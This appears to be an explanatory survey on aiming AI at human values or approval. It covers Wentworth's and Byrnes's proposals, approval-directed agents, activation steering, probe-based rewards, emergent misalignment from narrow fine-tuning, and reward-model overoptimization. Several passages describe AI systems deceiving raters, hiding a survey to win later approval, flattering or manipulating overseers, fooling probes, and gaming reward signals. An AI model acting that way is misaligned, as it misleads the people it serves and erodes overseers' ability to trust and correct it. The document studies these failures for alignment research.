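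Alignment would happen "by default" if ordinary training led the system to pursue this concept without anyone having to locate it. Developers train on feedback, which is a proxy for what people value. A system that already represents human values can score well by using that representation, but it may score better by learning how the raters judge, including their mistakes. Suppose raters pick the better of two replies 95 percent of the time and otherwise pick the longer one. Five mistakes in 100 comparisons look like noise, but 5,000 in 100,000 are enough for the system to learn that raters favor longer replies. Alignment by default therefore requires feedback good enough to point the system to human values but not good enough for it to learn how the raters judge, and Wentworth concedes that there may be no such middle range.

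He gives this step a 10 to 20 percent chance if the representation exists. Multiplying by the 70 percent chance that it exists gives 7 to 14 percent for both, in line with his overall estimate of about 10 percent. He considers deception the most likely failure. If developers try many training schemes and keep the systems that seem to behave well, they select for the appearance of good behavior. Nobody could be sure that a system was aligned, but one that was would pursue human values themselves instead of an approximation, so it could help design its successors without errors growing from one generation to the next.

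These percentages are one person's guesses. Later experiments support the idea that feedback training builds on what a model already represents. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons, and the resulting models had different priorities. But if both had been using one natural concept of human values, their priorities should have been more alike.

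### Redirecting a system's search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes that developers who can see inside a system connect the concept directly to its decisions, rather than rely on luck. He assumes that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it, as a satnav plans a route to whatever destination the driver enters. Developers would find the search process and the concept they want, then set that concept as the search's goal.

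The concept could be what the user intends instead of human values, and Wentworth guesses that this would be easier to express in a network's internal terms. The method would remove the risk that a system learns a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Developers would still have to decide which goal to choose, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

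Some commenters on the original post doubted that AI systems will have a search process of this kind. One argued that searching is slow, so a trained system might consider only ten plans and choose the best. Most of its intelligence would then be in the process that suggested those plans, and changing the goal might not change the suggestions. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which searches quickly because it has shortcuts for telling which moves are likely to win. Those shortcuts would be useless if its goal were to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide wherever the exit is. He added that people switch goals all the time, and described a colleague whose tasks ranged from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to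 moderating online debates.

Experiments on language models don't settle this. Gilg and colleagues' work on Gemma suggests that developers can sometimes change a model's choices by steering it along a direction, even if the model doesn't normally depend on that direction.

In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth also warns against assuming that networks store concepts as directions. Directions are easy to measure, but the natural units may be different, and a direction that mixes several concepts may mean that researchers have chosen the wrong unit. The good-bad direction, which partly overlaps with "kind" and "beautiful", could be an example. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that a network may have only very fuzzy concepts for what we care about.

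A slightly inaccurate concept need not be a problem. Wentworth points out that optimizing a measure is safe if the measure is nearly right everywhere. Let *U* be how good an option really is and *M* its measured value, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If *m* is the option with the highest measured value and *u* is the best option, then

U(m) ≥ M(m) − ε ≥ M(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε

The chosen option is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. But if the measure is badly wrong for some options, optimization tends to lead to them. Wentworth's example is a Soviet nail factory that made useless tacks when planners measured output by number, and useless lumps of metal when they measured it by weight. An approval direction that is accurate in ordinary cases could fail in the same way in unusual ones.

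### Making human flourishing attractive

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, describes a related idea in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023). He considers a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, that learns much as a human brain does over a lifetime. One part would produce thoughts, and another would score how attractive each thought is. He calls this score valence, meaning how strongly a thought motivates the system rather than how pleasant it is.

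In Byrnes's analogy, a person hears their greatest idol say that the moon is wonderful and becomes a moon enthusiast, who might collect moon trading cards, volunteer for a lunar mission and oppose a villain who plans to blow up the moon. Byrnes explains this by treating a thought's score as roughly a weighted average of the scores of its parts. If "the moon" has a weight of 0.6 in the thought of a moon poster, and its score rises from 0 to 10, the thought's score rises by 6. A plain average would also make blowing up the moon attractive, because that thought also includes the moon. Byrnes thinks the sign flips when the moon is first present in a thought and then absent, but he is unsure of the details.

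Developers would let the AI learn the concept of human flourishing from human language, find the activations for that concept, and give them a very high score. The AI would then favour plans that involve human flourishing. Byrnes doesn't expect the AI to make itself believe that everyone is flourishing, because it would judge a plan to do so by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon doesn't want to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon.

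Byrnes chose human flourishing partly because he thinks developers could find the concept in the AI's activations. They could show the AI videos and record which activations occur when someone says "human flourishing". The concept "I am being helpful" would be harder to find, because developers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and it might behave the same way if it were pretending. Byrnes concedes that the videos might instead lead developers to the concept of a person *saying* "human flourishing", so they would need to study when else those activations occur.

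Byrnes concedes other weaknesses. The concept is a loose bundle of associations that may no longer fit together as the AI learns more, and developers would have no control over what it cared about then. The AI might stop people from transforming themselves with technology, because transformed people fit "human flourishing" less well. An AI that valued only flourishing might neglect to recharge its batteries, but one that learned to value recharging for its own sake might eventually put such goals ahead of flourishing. Developers would also have to intervene after the AI had learned the concept but before it could resist. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future, but that it was the least bad one he knew.

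### Approval now and approval later

The flourishing plan aims at a concept of what is good. A developer could instead aim at a prediction of what people would approve of, or at the approval people actually give. The table compares these three targets for an AI planning the bypass.

| Target | What the AI goes by | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What is good | Its own concept of what is good for the town | The concept is of something else |
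| Predicted approval | Its prediction of how residents would judge the plan | The prediction is wrong, or it correctly predicts a mistaken judgement |
| Actual approval | The residents' own verdict | The AI misleads the residents |

Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents are meant to rely on a real person's approval without having a reason to mislead that person. In the first section's example, Arthur chooses each action by how Hugh would rate it. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes explains the idea using Abram Demski's 2018 comparison. An agent that tries to get a high output from its own scoring rule has a reason to rewrite the rule, but if it judges plans by its current rule, rewriting the rule usually scores badly. Similarly, an agent that tries to win a person's approval later has a reason to deceive or brainwash them, but if it goes by their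 present judgement of the plan, deception scores badly because they object to it.

Suppose Arthur is considering what to do with a noise survey that makes the bypass look bad.

| Plan | Hugh's rating of the plan now | Hugh's rating after Arthur carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the survey | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Hide the survey | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Arthur hides the survey if he seeks Hugh's future approval, but publishes it if he goes by Hugh's present approval. The present rating protects Hugh only if it is based on everything the plan involves. If Hugh hears only that Arthur will "publish a short summary", he may approve without knowing that the summary leaves out the noise.

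Demski saw two difficulties with this in practice. No person could inspect every plan the agent considers, since even a human considers several a second. The agent would therefore need a learned substitute for Hugh, which could come to differ from him. The substitute also couldn't judge a plan that relied on science Hugh didn't understand. Christiano proposed to deal with both difficulties through iterated distillation and amplification (the "IDA" of Byrnes's title), in which an AI learns to imitate a person who has help from earlier versions of it. Byrnes doubts that this would work well. Without a solution of this kind, an agent meant to follow Hugh's actual approval ends up relying on predictions of it.

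### The concept of what looks good

Leo Gao (2023), in *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, argues that the concept a model learns may not be the one developers want. People use some mental procedure to decide whether something is a tree, and a good enough fake can fool them. A model needs to learn this procedure to predict human behaviour, because people who see a convincing fake will write about a tree. Its predictions benefit much less from the concept of what is *actually* a tree, meaning what people would conclude if they studied biology indefinitely. That concept may not even be well defined, because their conclusions might never settle.

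The same argument applies to values. Suppose a body of text describes 1,000 acts, and the writers praise 20 of them that look good but do hidden harm. A model that uses the concept "looks good to people" can correctly predict the praise or blame for all 1,000 acts, while one that uses "is good" gets only 980 right. Training for prediction therefore favours "looks good to people". If developers find this concept and direct a powerful system towards it, the system will pursue whatever people would judge to be good, even when they are wrong.

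Gao argues that asking the model for what is *really* good doesn't solve the problem, because the model still has to work out what those words refer to. More human feedback may not help either. One commenter suggested that a model rewarded by a person for cutting down trees would have to learn how human concepts correspond to reality. Gao replied that the model could replace the tree with a papier-mâché one, since the same procedure would still produce the feedback.

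Gao discusses a counterargument by Collin Burns about the related problem of distinguishing what is true from what people believe. Burns argues that a list of correct answers to questions beyond human knowledge would be enough to tell the two apart, so the difference should have a fairly short description. Gao answers that a short description can require an enormous amount of computation, and that a network may not learn it. In mathematics, a proof can at least settle such questions later, but nobody has a comparable way to settle what is good.

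The experiments in earlier sections don't answer this objection, because their labels came from people's judgements or from other models. Lu and colleagues came closest, finding that one direction in Qwen2.5-72B tracked the truth better than the model's own answers did. This shows that a model can represent information that its answers don't reflect, but the test concerned alphabetical order, which people rarely get wrong.

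The objection matters less for modest uses. When a reader suggested that a concept of human judgement might be good enough for an honest system that isn't optimizing very hard, Gao agreed that this was plausible but said he was thinking of far more capable systems. Even a developer who wants approval has to decide whether to use people's judgements from before or after they learn the relevant facts. Residents who haven't seen the noise survey, for example, may approve of a road that they would reject after reading it.

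### When nobody is there to check

A model's prediction of human approval may also lose its meaning when no real person is there to check it. During training, a person's answers correct the predictions. Later, the system has to act where nobody is watching or the situation is too complex for anyone to judge. The prediction then refers only to something inside the model. If the model represents the world in terms very unlike ours, this could be something that merely coincided with the person's judgement during training. An extreme example is a model that represents the world as quantum fields and has learned to predict the sound waves in a room where a philosopher gives opinions. When the philosopher leaves, the model can still predict the sound waves, but they no longer express any opinions.

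One reply to this objection relies on natural abstractions. If the philosopher's beliefs are the simplest summary of what the philosopher says in different places and at different times, a network with limited capacity should learn those beliefs instead of the sound waves. The concept should then keep its meaning even in an empty room. Learning from text also constantly requires a model to infer what people think. Much of Gao's remaining optimism rests on the possibility that some concepts are universal, but he expects the concepts of more capable systems to differ more from ours. Radwan and colleagues found similar valence axes in several language models, which mildly supports the idea of shared concepts. But all those models learned from human text, and valence is a much simpler concept than informed approval.

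Continued feedback would not fully solve the problem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes a dilemma for any system that learns what is good or honest from labels. If it keeps learning from new labels, it will eventually reach situations, such as those created by new technology, where the labels no longer match what developers intended. If it stops, its understanding of the world will keep changing until what it learned from the old labels no longer has the same meaning. He finds neither option acceptable but leans towards continuing, partly because people already keep learning in this way.

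### Approval as an innate drive

Byrnes's *My AGI safety research* (2025) lists the flourishing plan as one of two kinds of plan he has had in mind since at least 2022. The other kind would borrow from human social instincts to change the AI's reward function, the rule that determines what the AI finds rewarding and so shapes its desires. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes the picture of the brain behind this work, in which one subsystem learns a model of the world and makes plans while another steers the learning.

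Byrnes thinks that one circuit in the steering subsystem produces much of human social behaviour. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides its effects into four kinds of reward, depending on whether we see someone as a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about us.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about us |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: we enjoy their happiness | Approval: we enjoy their good opinion |
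| Enemy | Schadenfreude: we enjoy their suffering | Provocation: we enjoy upsetting them |

Approval Reward, as Byrnes calls it, is strongest when someone we like is paying attention to us, but it carries over to people we only imagine. This would explain why it produces pride as well as status-seeking. In Byrnes's example, Alex admires an honesty-loving man, also named Hugh. Alex wants Hugh's praise, and this desire alone could tempt him to fake honesty. But when he considers tricking Hugh, he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan, which is immediately unpleasant. An imagined person is judging the plan while Alex considers it, as in an approval-directed agent. This works even if the admired person is a cartoon character, whom nobody can deceive.

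*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025) contrasts Approval Reward with ordinary reward training. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button when they see a robot follow the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want people to *notice* it following the rules. Approval Reward responds to thoughts as well as behaviour, so people also come to want to have the desires that their friends and idols would admire. They follow norms even when nobody is watching, and take pride in doing so.

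It's less clear that approval explains why people punish others for breaking norms. A commenter on *Social drives 2* (2025) argued that punishing liars wins approval only where people already take punishment as a sign of valuing honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, for example when two sisters want different dinners. Others learn that anger at an act shows dislike of it, and people can then win approval by showing anger at the right things. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival view, in which people have mental machinery dedicated to learning, following and enforcing norms. If that view is correct, an AI with Approval Reward alone might not follow norms as people do. Byrnes's account is still a hypothesis, since nobody has identified the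 groups of neurons that he thinks distinguish friends from enemies.

In a comment on the “6 reasons” essay, he says he hopes he didn't imply that Approval Reward is a finished solution. Language models show some approval-seeking behaviour because they imitate people, but researchers disagree about whether it would last in more capable models. An AGI that learned mainly from rewards would have no drive for approval unless programmers wrote one in, and they don't yet know how. The AI might also care about the wrong things, such as the feelings of teddy bears. Honesty that depends on a chance of getting caught could disappear in a system powerful enough never to be caught.

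A more basic problem is that developers could choose whose approval the AI wants, but not how the AI gets it. Suppose they make it admire Hugh. It would be rewarded for acts that Hugh praised, and not all of those would be honest. Byrnes thinks the AI would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because how it comes across helps it predict Hugh's reaction. It might then flatter Hugh to win his approval now, or manipulate him to secure it later.

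Byrnes therefore prefers to start from something the AI enjoys for its own sake. A person who loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers and then take pride in being a connoisseur. In the same way, an AI that disliked confusion might come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth, even with people who didn't want to hear it. Approval would still help turn that preference into pride, but it would no longer determine what the AI was proud of. Byrnes expects this approach to fail, but currently thinks the alternatives are worse.

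## Methods that steer or train a model with an evaluative direction

Most of the proposals in the previous section remain untested, but researchers already use simpler directions to change how language models behave. They edit activations while a model runs, train its weights so that its activations resemble those of preferred behaviour, or use a probe's score as a reward. They have targeted sentiment, named values, rated preference and factual accuracy, but none of them first showed that a direction tracked approval separately from closely related concepts.

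### Editing activations at run time

A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its last hidden state (the activation at the top layer) by a matrix with one row per token. These scores are called logits. In *Constructing Your Model’s Value Distinction*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared the logits of seven positive words, such as "awesome", with those of seven negative words as models wrote film reviews. Training a GPT-2 model to prefer positive reviews made the gap between the two sets far wider. In Llama 2, however, the chat version's gap was close to the base version's until a prompt asked for positive reviews. The gap may therefore reflect the tone of the current review more than any lasting value.

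Their method, anchor-words tuning, widens this gap directly. It uses nine positive words (including "good", "enjoy" and "favorite") and nine negative ones. The gap is a projection onto a fixed direction *d*:

gap = *h·d*, where *d* = mean row of *W* for the positive words − mean row for the negative words

At each token, the method takes up to 60 small steps that increase the gap, with a penalty for moving *h* too far. Since the gap is linear in *h*, every step moves *h* along *d*, and the penalty only reduces how far *h* moves. With a step size of 2 and no explicit penalty, 60 steps turn *h* into *h* + 120*d*, which is ordinary steering.

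The edit also comes after all the layers that process context, so it adds the same amount to a given word's logit in every sentence. For example, it lowers the logit of "awful" equally whether the text is about a film or a famine. The method changes the model's word choice without changing its evaluation of what the words describe.

On film reviews, anchor-words tuning raised the average sentiment-classifier score of Llama 3 8B's text from 1.92 to 4.36. Picking the best of 16 replies reached 3.31, and a slower search method reached 4.20. Fine-tuning the whole model did better than anchor-words tuning. A method that adds positive words can easily raise a sentiment classifier's score, so this is weak evidence of better values. People rated the fluency of Llama 2 7B's text at 2.99 out of 5 with the method and 3.18 without it.

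Yang and colleagues also tried to make replies more helpful and less harmful. Good anchor words for this are hard to pick by hand, so they used the words whose probability differed most between Llama 2's chat and base versions. GPT-4o preferred the base 7B model's replies to a set of reference replies 16 percent of the time without the method and 30 percent with it, compared with 46 percent for the chat model. The method closed about half of the gap between the base and chat models, using words taken from a model that developers had already aligned.

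Controlled value vector activation edits earlier layers, where a change can still affect how the model processes the text. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) found vectors for the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, tradition and benevolence. When they asked GPT-4o for examples of "security", many were about digital or financial security, so a probe could have learned those topics instead of the value. To prevent this, they had GPT-4o write each example and then rewrite it to oppose the value, keeping the setting and sentence structure the same. In one pair, a school principal either introduces an anti-bullying program or decides against one.

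A linear classifier trained on these pairs gives the probability that an activation *e* expresses the value:

P(*e*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w·e* + *b*))

The value vector *v* is *w* scaled to length 1. If P is below a chosen target P₀, the method adds ε*v*, the smallest push along *v* that reaches the target:

ε = [ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − *w·e* − *b*] / ‖*w*‖

For example, let *w* = (3, 4), *b* = −1 and *e* = (1, −1). Then *w·e* + *b* = −2, so P is 0.12. Raising P to 0.9 requires a sum of 2.20, so ε = (2.20 + 2) / 5 = 0.84. If P were already above 0.9, the method would leave the activation unchanged. The method also has a gate, a separate classifier that allows the push only when the user's question concerns the value.

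Three people judged how often Llama-2-7B-chat's answers prioritized the target value. Averaged across the three, the rate was 83 percent with this method, 49 percent with a standard difference-of-means steering vector, and 38 percent with a prompt to role-play someone who holds the value. The method also worked when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value.

The gate prevented most of the damage to general ability. On four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the unedited model scored 0.476. The edited model scored 0.455 with the gate and 0.272 without it, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. But Jin and colleagues chose these subjects because they were unrelated to the values, so the gate mostly stayed shut. They didn't report how well the model reasons when a question opens the gate, as a hard question about medical ethics might.

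The ten vectors also overlap in ways that don't match Schwartz's theory. Security and self-direction are opposing values in the theory, but their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.51, so pushing a model towards security could also push it towards self-direction. The method handles one value at a time. Approval would often require combining several, but early attempts to do this with set weights worked poorly.

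### Training activations to resemble preferred ones

In 2023, the standard way to train a model on preferences was to fit a reward model and then use reinforcement learning, which took a lot of compute and was often unstable. Direct preference optimization had just removed the separate reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023; presented at a conference in 2024) proposed training the activations themselves.

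They first taught a model the difference between preferred and dispreferred replies. In one version, a single model learned to write either kind on instruction. In the other, two copies each learned one kind. They then ran the same question and reply through the model under both conditions and subtracted the activations at each layer *l*:

*v_l* = activations under the "preferred" condition − activations under the "dispreferred" condition

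Finally, they trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make the original model's activations match a shifted target:

loss = ‖activations with adapter − (original activations + α*v_l*)‖

The number α sets the size of the shift. After training, the adapter produces the shift without any run-time edit. The method calculates the difference token by token, so it doesn't require preference to be one fixed direction.

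The table compares versions of Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 judged the win rates, which are against an older OpenAI model.

| Training method | Win rate | Average on six ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | not reported | 54.9 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred replies | 73.5% | 55.9 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 44.7% | 56.2 |
| Direct preference optimization | 83.7% | 56.5 |
| Activation training, two models | 87.0% | 56.6 |
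| Activation training, one model | 87.4% | 57.3 |

General ability didn't suffer. The large win over reinforcement learning means little, because that baseline did much worse than simple fine-tuning on the preferred replies and was probably poorly tuned. Direct preference optimization is a fairer comparison. Human judges preferred the single-model version 41 percent of the time and direct preference optimization 21 percent of the time, and called the rest ties.

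Liu and colleagues got worse results when they skipped the first step and extracted the difference from a model that hadn't been trained on the preference data. Since the method worked best on a model that had just learned the raters' preferences, its success, like that of reward models, doesn't show that the model had the concept before that training.

Later work used directions to control which parts of the preference data a model learns. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat a reward as a sum of scores for many concepts, some of which the developer never meant to reward. If a probe can measure an unwanted concept, the developer can subtract its score *s* from the reward *r*:

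new reward = *r* − λ*s*

Suppose a flattering reply has a reward of 5 and a flattery score of 2, while a plain reply has a reward of 4 and a flattery score of 0. Subtracting λ times the flattery score from the reward, with λ = 1, leaves the flattering reply with 3 and the plain reply with 4. A developer can also steer the model *towards* flattery during training and switch the steering off afterwards. Because the steering already accounts for the flattery in the preferred replies, training does less to build it into the weights.

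Bhalla and colleagues tested steering and reward subtraction by planting traits such as overconfidence and formality in 5 percent of the training prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. Both methods substantially reduced the traits, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. For approval, the same subtraction could remove pleasantness or agreement from a preference reward if a probe can measure them separately.

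### A probe as the reward

*Features as Rewards* is the most thorough test of a probe as a training signal. It targets hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. The interpretability company Goodfire used Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, used web search to label the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not.

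Goodfire trained four probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's labels. One finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim, and another estimates the probability that a claim is false. The other two judge attempts to deal with a false claim, one for retractions and one for corrections. These probes use attention to combine activations from many tokens, so they aren't single directions in the strict sense. Training then repeats this loop:

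1. The model writes an answer, and the first two probes flag claims that are probably false.
2. In a separate context, the model chooses to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and writes a response.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads that response, and the retraction or correction probe scores the frozen copy's activations.
4. The score is multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the original model supplies. Reinforcement learning then makes responses with high rewards more likely.

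The probes read activations from a frozen copy of the model, so the reward depends only on the text. If they read the model being trained, it might learn to change its own activations to raise the probe's score without writing anything better. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which later used a probe reward to train a generator of practice tasks, freezes the model its probe reads for the same reason. The model being trained could still find text that fools the probe. To avoid overfitting to any one probe, the paper also tried an ensemble. The next section discusses whether such probes stay accurate.

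After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. This used the probes to pick the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim. The total has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
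| Retractions and corrections deal with false claims directly | 13 |

Much of the benefit depends on the probes running while the model writes. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced hallucinations by roughly 30 percent. The system flagged only 56 percent of the trained model's hallucinations and failed to resolve 42 percent of those it flagged.

The side effects were small. The model made about as many factual claims as before (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and most other test scores changed by less than a point. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every response. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the probes may have learned some of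 its mistakes without this lowering their measured performance, although the researchers also audited labels by hand.

With 256 responses to choose from, selecting by probe score did nearly 15 percentage points better than selecting by the grades Gemma gave them when asked. Gemma's activations contained information about quality that its written grades didn't reflect.

To use this method for approval, a developer would need different labels. Gemini could look up whether a claim was true, but it could not look up whether residents would approve of a bypass after reading the noise survey. The developer would have to ask residents who had read it and, as with reward models, specify whose approval the probe should predict. The reward would also have to apply to a whole plan rather than to a few words, such as a false date, because people judge the whole plan, including what it leaves out.

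Even with such labels, the probe might learn what *looks* good to people rather than what is good, as Gao warned, and there is no equivalent of a web search to check for the difference. *Features as Rewards* lists sycophancy as a future target, which would be a good test case because people often approve of flattery until they notice it.

### Narrow training and broad changes in character

Training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared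 when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so it depended mostly on the apparent intent behind the code.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts a response as emergent misalignment if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data. One explanation is that models have a single good-bad control, and that bad examples of any kind push it towards bad. Anna Soligo and colleagues found support for this in 2025. They took the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers in models trained on different harmful datasets, and most of the resulting directions had cosine similarities above 0.8.

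In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with more varied data. They trained some models on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and others on the same content rewritten as computer code.

| Training data compared | Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
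| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

The high similarity between bad medical advice and unpopular tastes is striking because the tastes are harmless. Both datasets may move the model towards answers that people dislike. But bad medical advice resembled unpopular tastes in the same chat format more than it resembled the same advice rewritten as code, and a single good-bad control should not depend so heavily on format.

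Using the wrong direction can also do harm. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3 percent, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 percent. Li and colleagues could predict misbehaviour better from the distance between a question and the training data, measured in the original model's activations. Answers to closer questions were more harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm.

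Nadaf makes the best case for a shared cause. He had Qwen2.5-14B read identical replies after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in activations gave four directions for each of four fields, including code, and these sets overlapped far more than expected by chance. Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

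These results are hard to explain unless some structure in the model affects its behaviour in many fields. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice it was trained on, so it may have removed the model's ability to play a bad adviser at all. The structure has several dimensions and contrasts recklessness with caution, which is a narrower distinction than bad versus good. The three fine-tuned models in which Nadaf found closely matching changes were all trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for this kind of data.

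Other studies also find that the mechanisms behind misalignment are partly shared. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads most involved in misalignment in three versions of a small Qwen model, and three of the top five were the same in every version. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which studied a different route to misalignment, found subject-specific directions but no single "evilness" vector.

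*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* compared 265 values, such as playfulness and respect for intellectual property, in models at different stages of training. Many changed together along an axis from "safe" to "non-safe", and a separate axis ran from emotion to logic. The safety axis partly reflected a tendency to refuse requests, since refusing was often the answer that best expressed a "safe" value. The values still moved together on a new test without refusals, though less strongly. Training on preference pairs made Olmo-3-7B less safe by this measure, so preferred replies are not always the safer ones.

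The evidence better supports several correlated controls than a single good-bad control. Training a model to give kind medical advice might also improve its financial advice, but a developer could not count on it to improve the model's code.

### What each method assumes, costs and leaves behind

| Method | Assumption about the direction | Main costs | Effect after the intervention stops |
|---|---|---|---|
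| Editing activations | Moving along it has the desired effect in every context where the edit applies | Work at every token; possible loss of fluency and ability | None on new text |
| Training activations | The difference between preferred and dispreferred activations is worth copying | Preference pairs and two rounds of training | Lasts while the adapter is in place |
| Probe as reward | The probe ranks responses correctly, including new kinds that training produces | Labels, reinforcement learning and a frozen copy of the model | Changes to the weights last, but monitoring ends |

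If Goodfire switched off the probes in *Features as Rewards*, only the 10-point reduction in the model's own false claims would remain. The model would still be better at correcting mistakes, but it would have no signal for when to correct them.

Nadaf's experiments suggest that timing matters as much as the choice of direction. Removing the shared directions during fine-tuning prevented misalignment completely, but removing them from an already misaligned model as it wrote answers eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Editing the weights afterwards didn't work either. In one test, the edited model became misaligned again at the same steering strength as the unedited one. A developer who wants a lasting effect therefore has reason to intervene during training. The method still matters, though. In another experiment Nadaf cites, steering *away* from a bad persona during fine-tuning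 raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent.

*Toward Stable Value Alignment* argues that values in the residual stream are too fragile to guide a model consistently, and proposes keeping them in a separate module. This might make the values more stable, but the module would still need to represent correctly what people approve of.

Lasting effects are also harder to undo. If a direction added at run time turns out to track pleasantness instead of approval, the developer can just switch it off. An adapter is nearly as easy to remove. But after reinforcement learning on the same direction, the developer would have to retrain from an earlier version of the model.

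## What happens when approval is optimized

A direction that ranks ordinary text almost perfectly can still be a poor target for training. Developers test it on text that people or models already write, but training pushes the model toward whatever scores highest, which may be nothing like the test examples.

### A direction that is mostly right

Suppose a learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with true approval, and the rest is a nuisance quality such as cheerfulness. A little extra cheerfulness does hardly any harm, but the harm grows with the square of the amount.

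If a developer pushes a system a distance *r* along this direction, the system moves 0.9*r* towards what people approve of. By Pythagoras's theorem, the square of its movement towards cheerfulness is *r*² − (0.9*r*)² = 0.19*r*². If each squared unit costs 0.1 units of value, then

true value = 0.9*r* − 0.1(0.19)*r*²

The measured score is simply *r*.

| Measured score | Gain in approval | Harm from cheerfulness | True value |
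|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 21.6 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| 40 | 36.0 | 30.4 | 5.6 |
| 47 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 54.0 | 68.4 | −14.4 |

True value peaks near *r* = 24 and returns to zero near *r* = 47, while the measured score keeps rising. If ordinary text never scores above 3, the harm on such text is at most 0.2, which would be barely detectable in a test. A better direction only postpones the decline, with the peak moving to about *r* = 49 at a cosine of 0.95.

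### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found curves of this shape in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge. They used this judge to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of those labels. Then they optimized replies for a proxy's score and used the original judge to score the results.

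One way to optimize is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far this moves the output from the model's usual replies, the researchers used the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as its square root, the judge's score followed

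score = *d*(α − β*d*)

The constructed example has the same form, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.019. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then found that it still fit up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, *d*(α − β ln *d*), that also rises and then falls. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, were more robust to optimization.

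Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1. Choosing replies with high scores then partly favors those with lucky errors, but 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent, of any rise in the score is a gain in true quality. True quality therefore rises more slowly than the score but never declines. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from replies that are unlike the proxy's training data.

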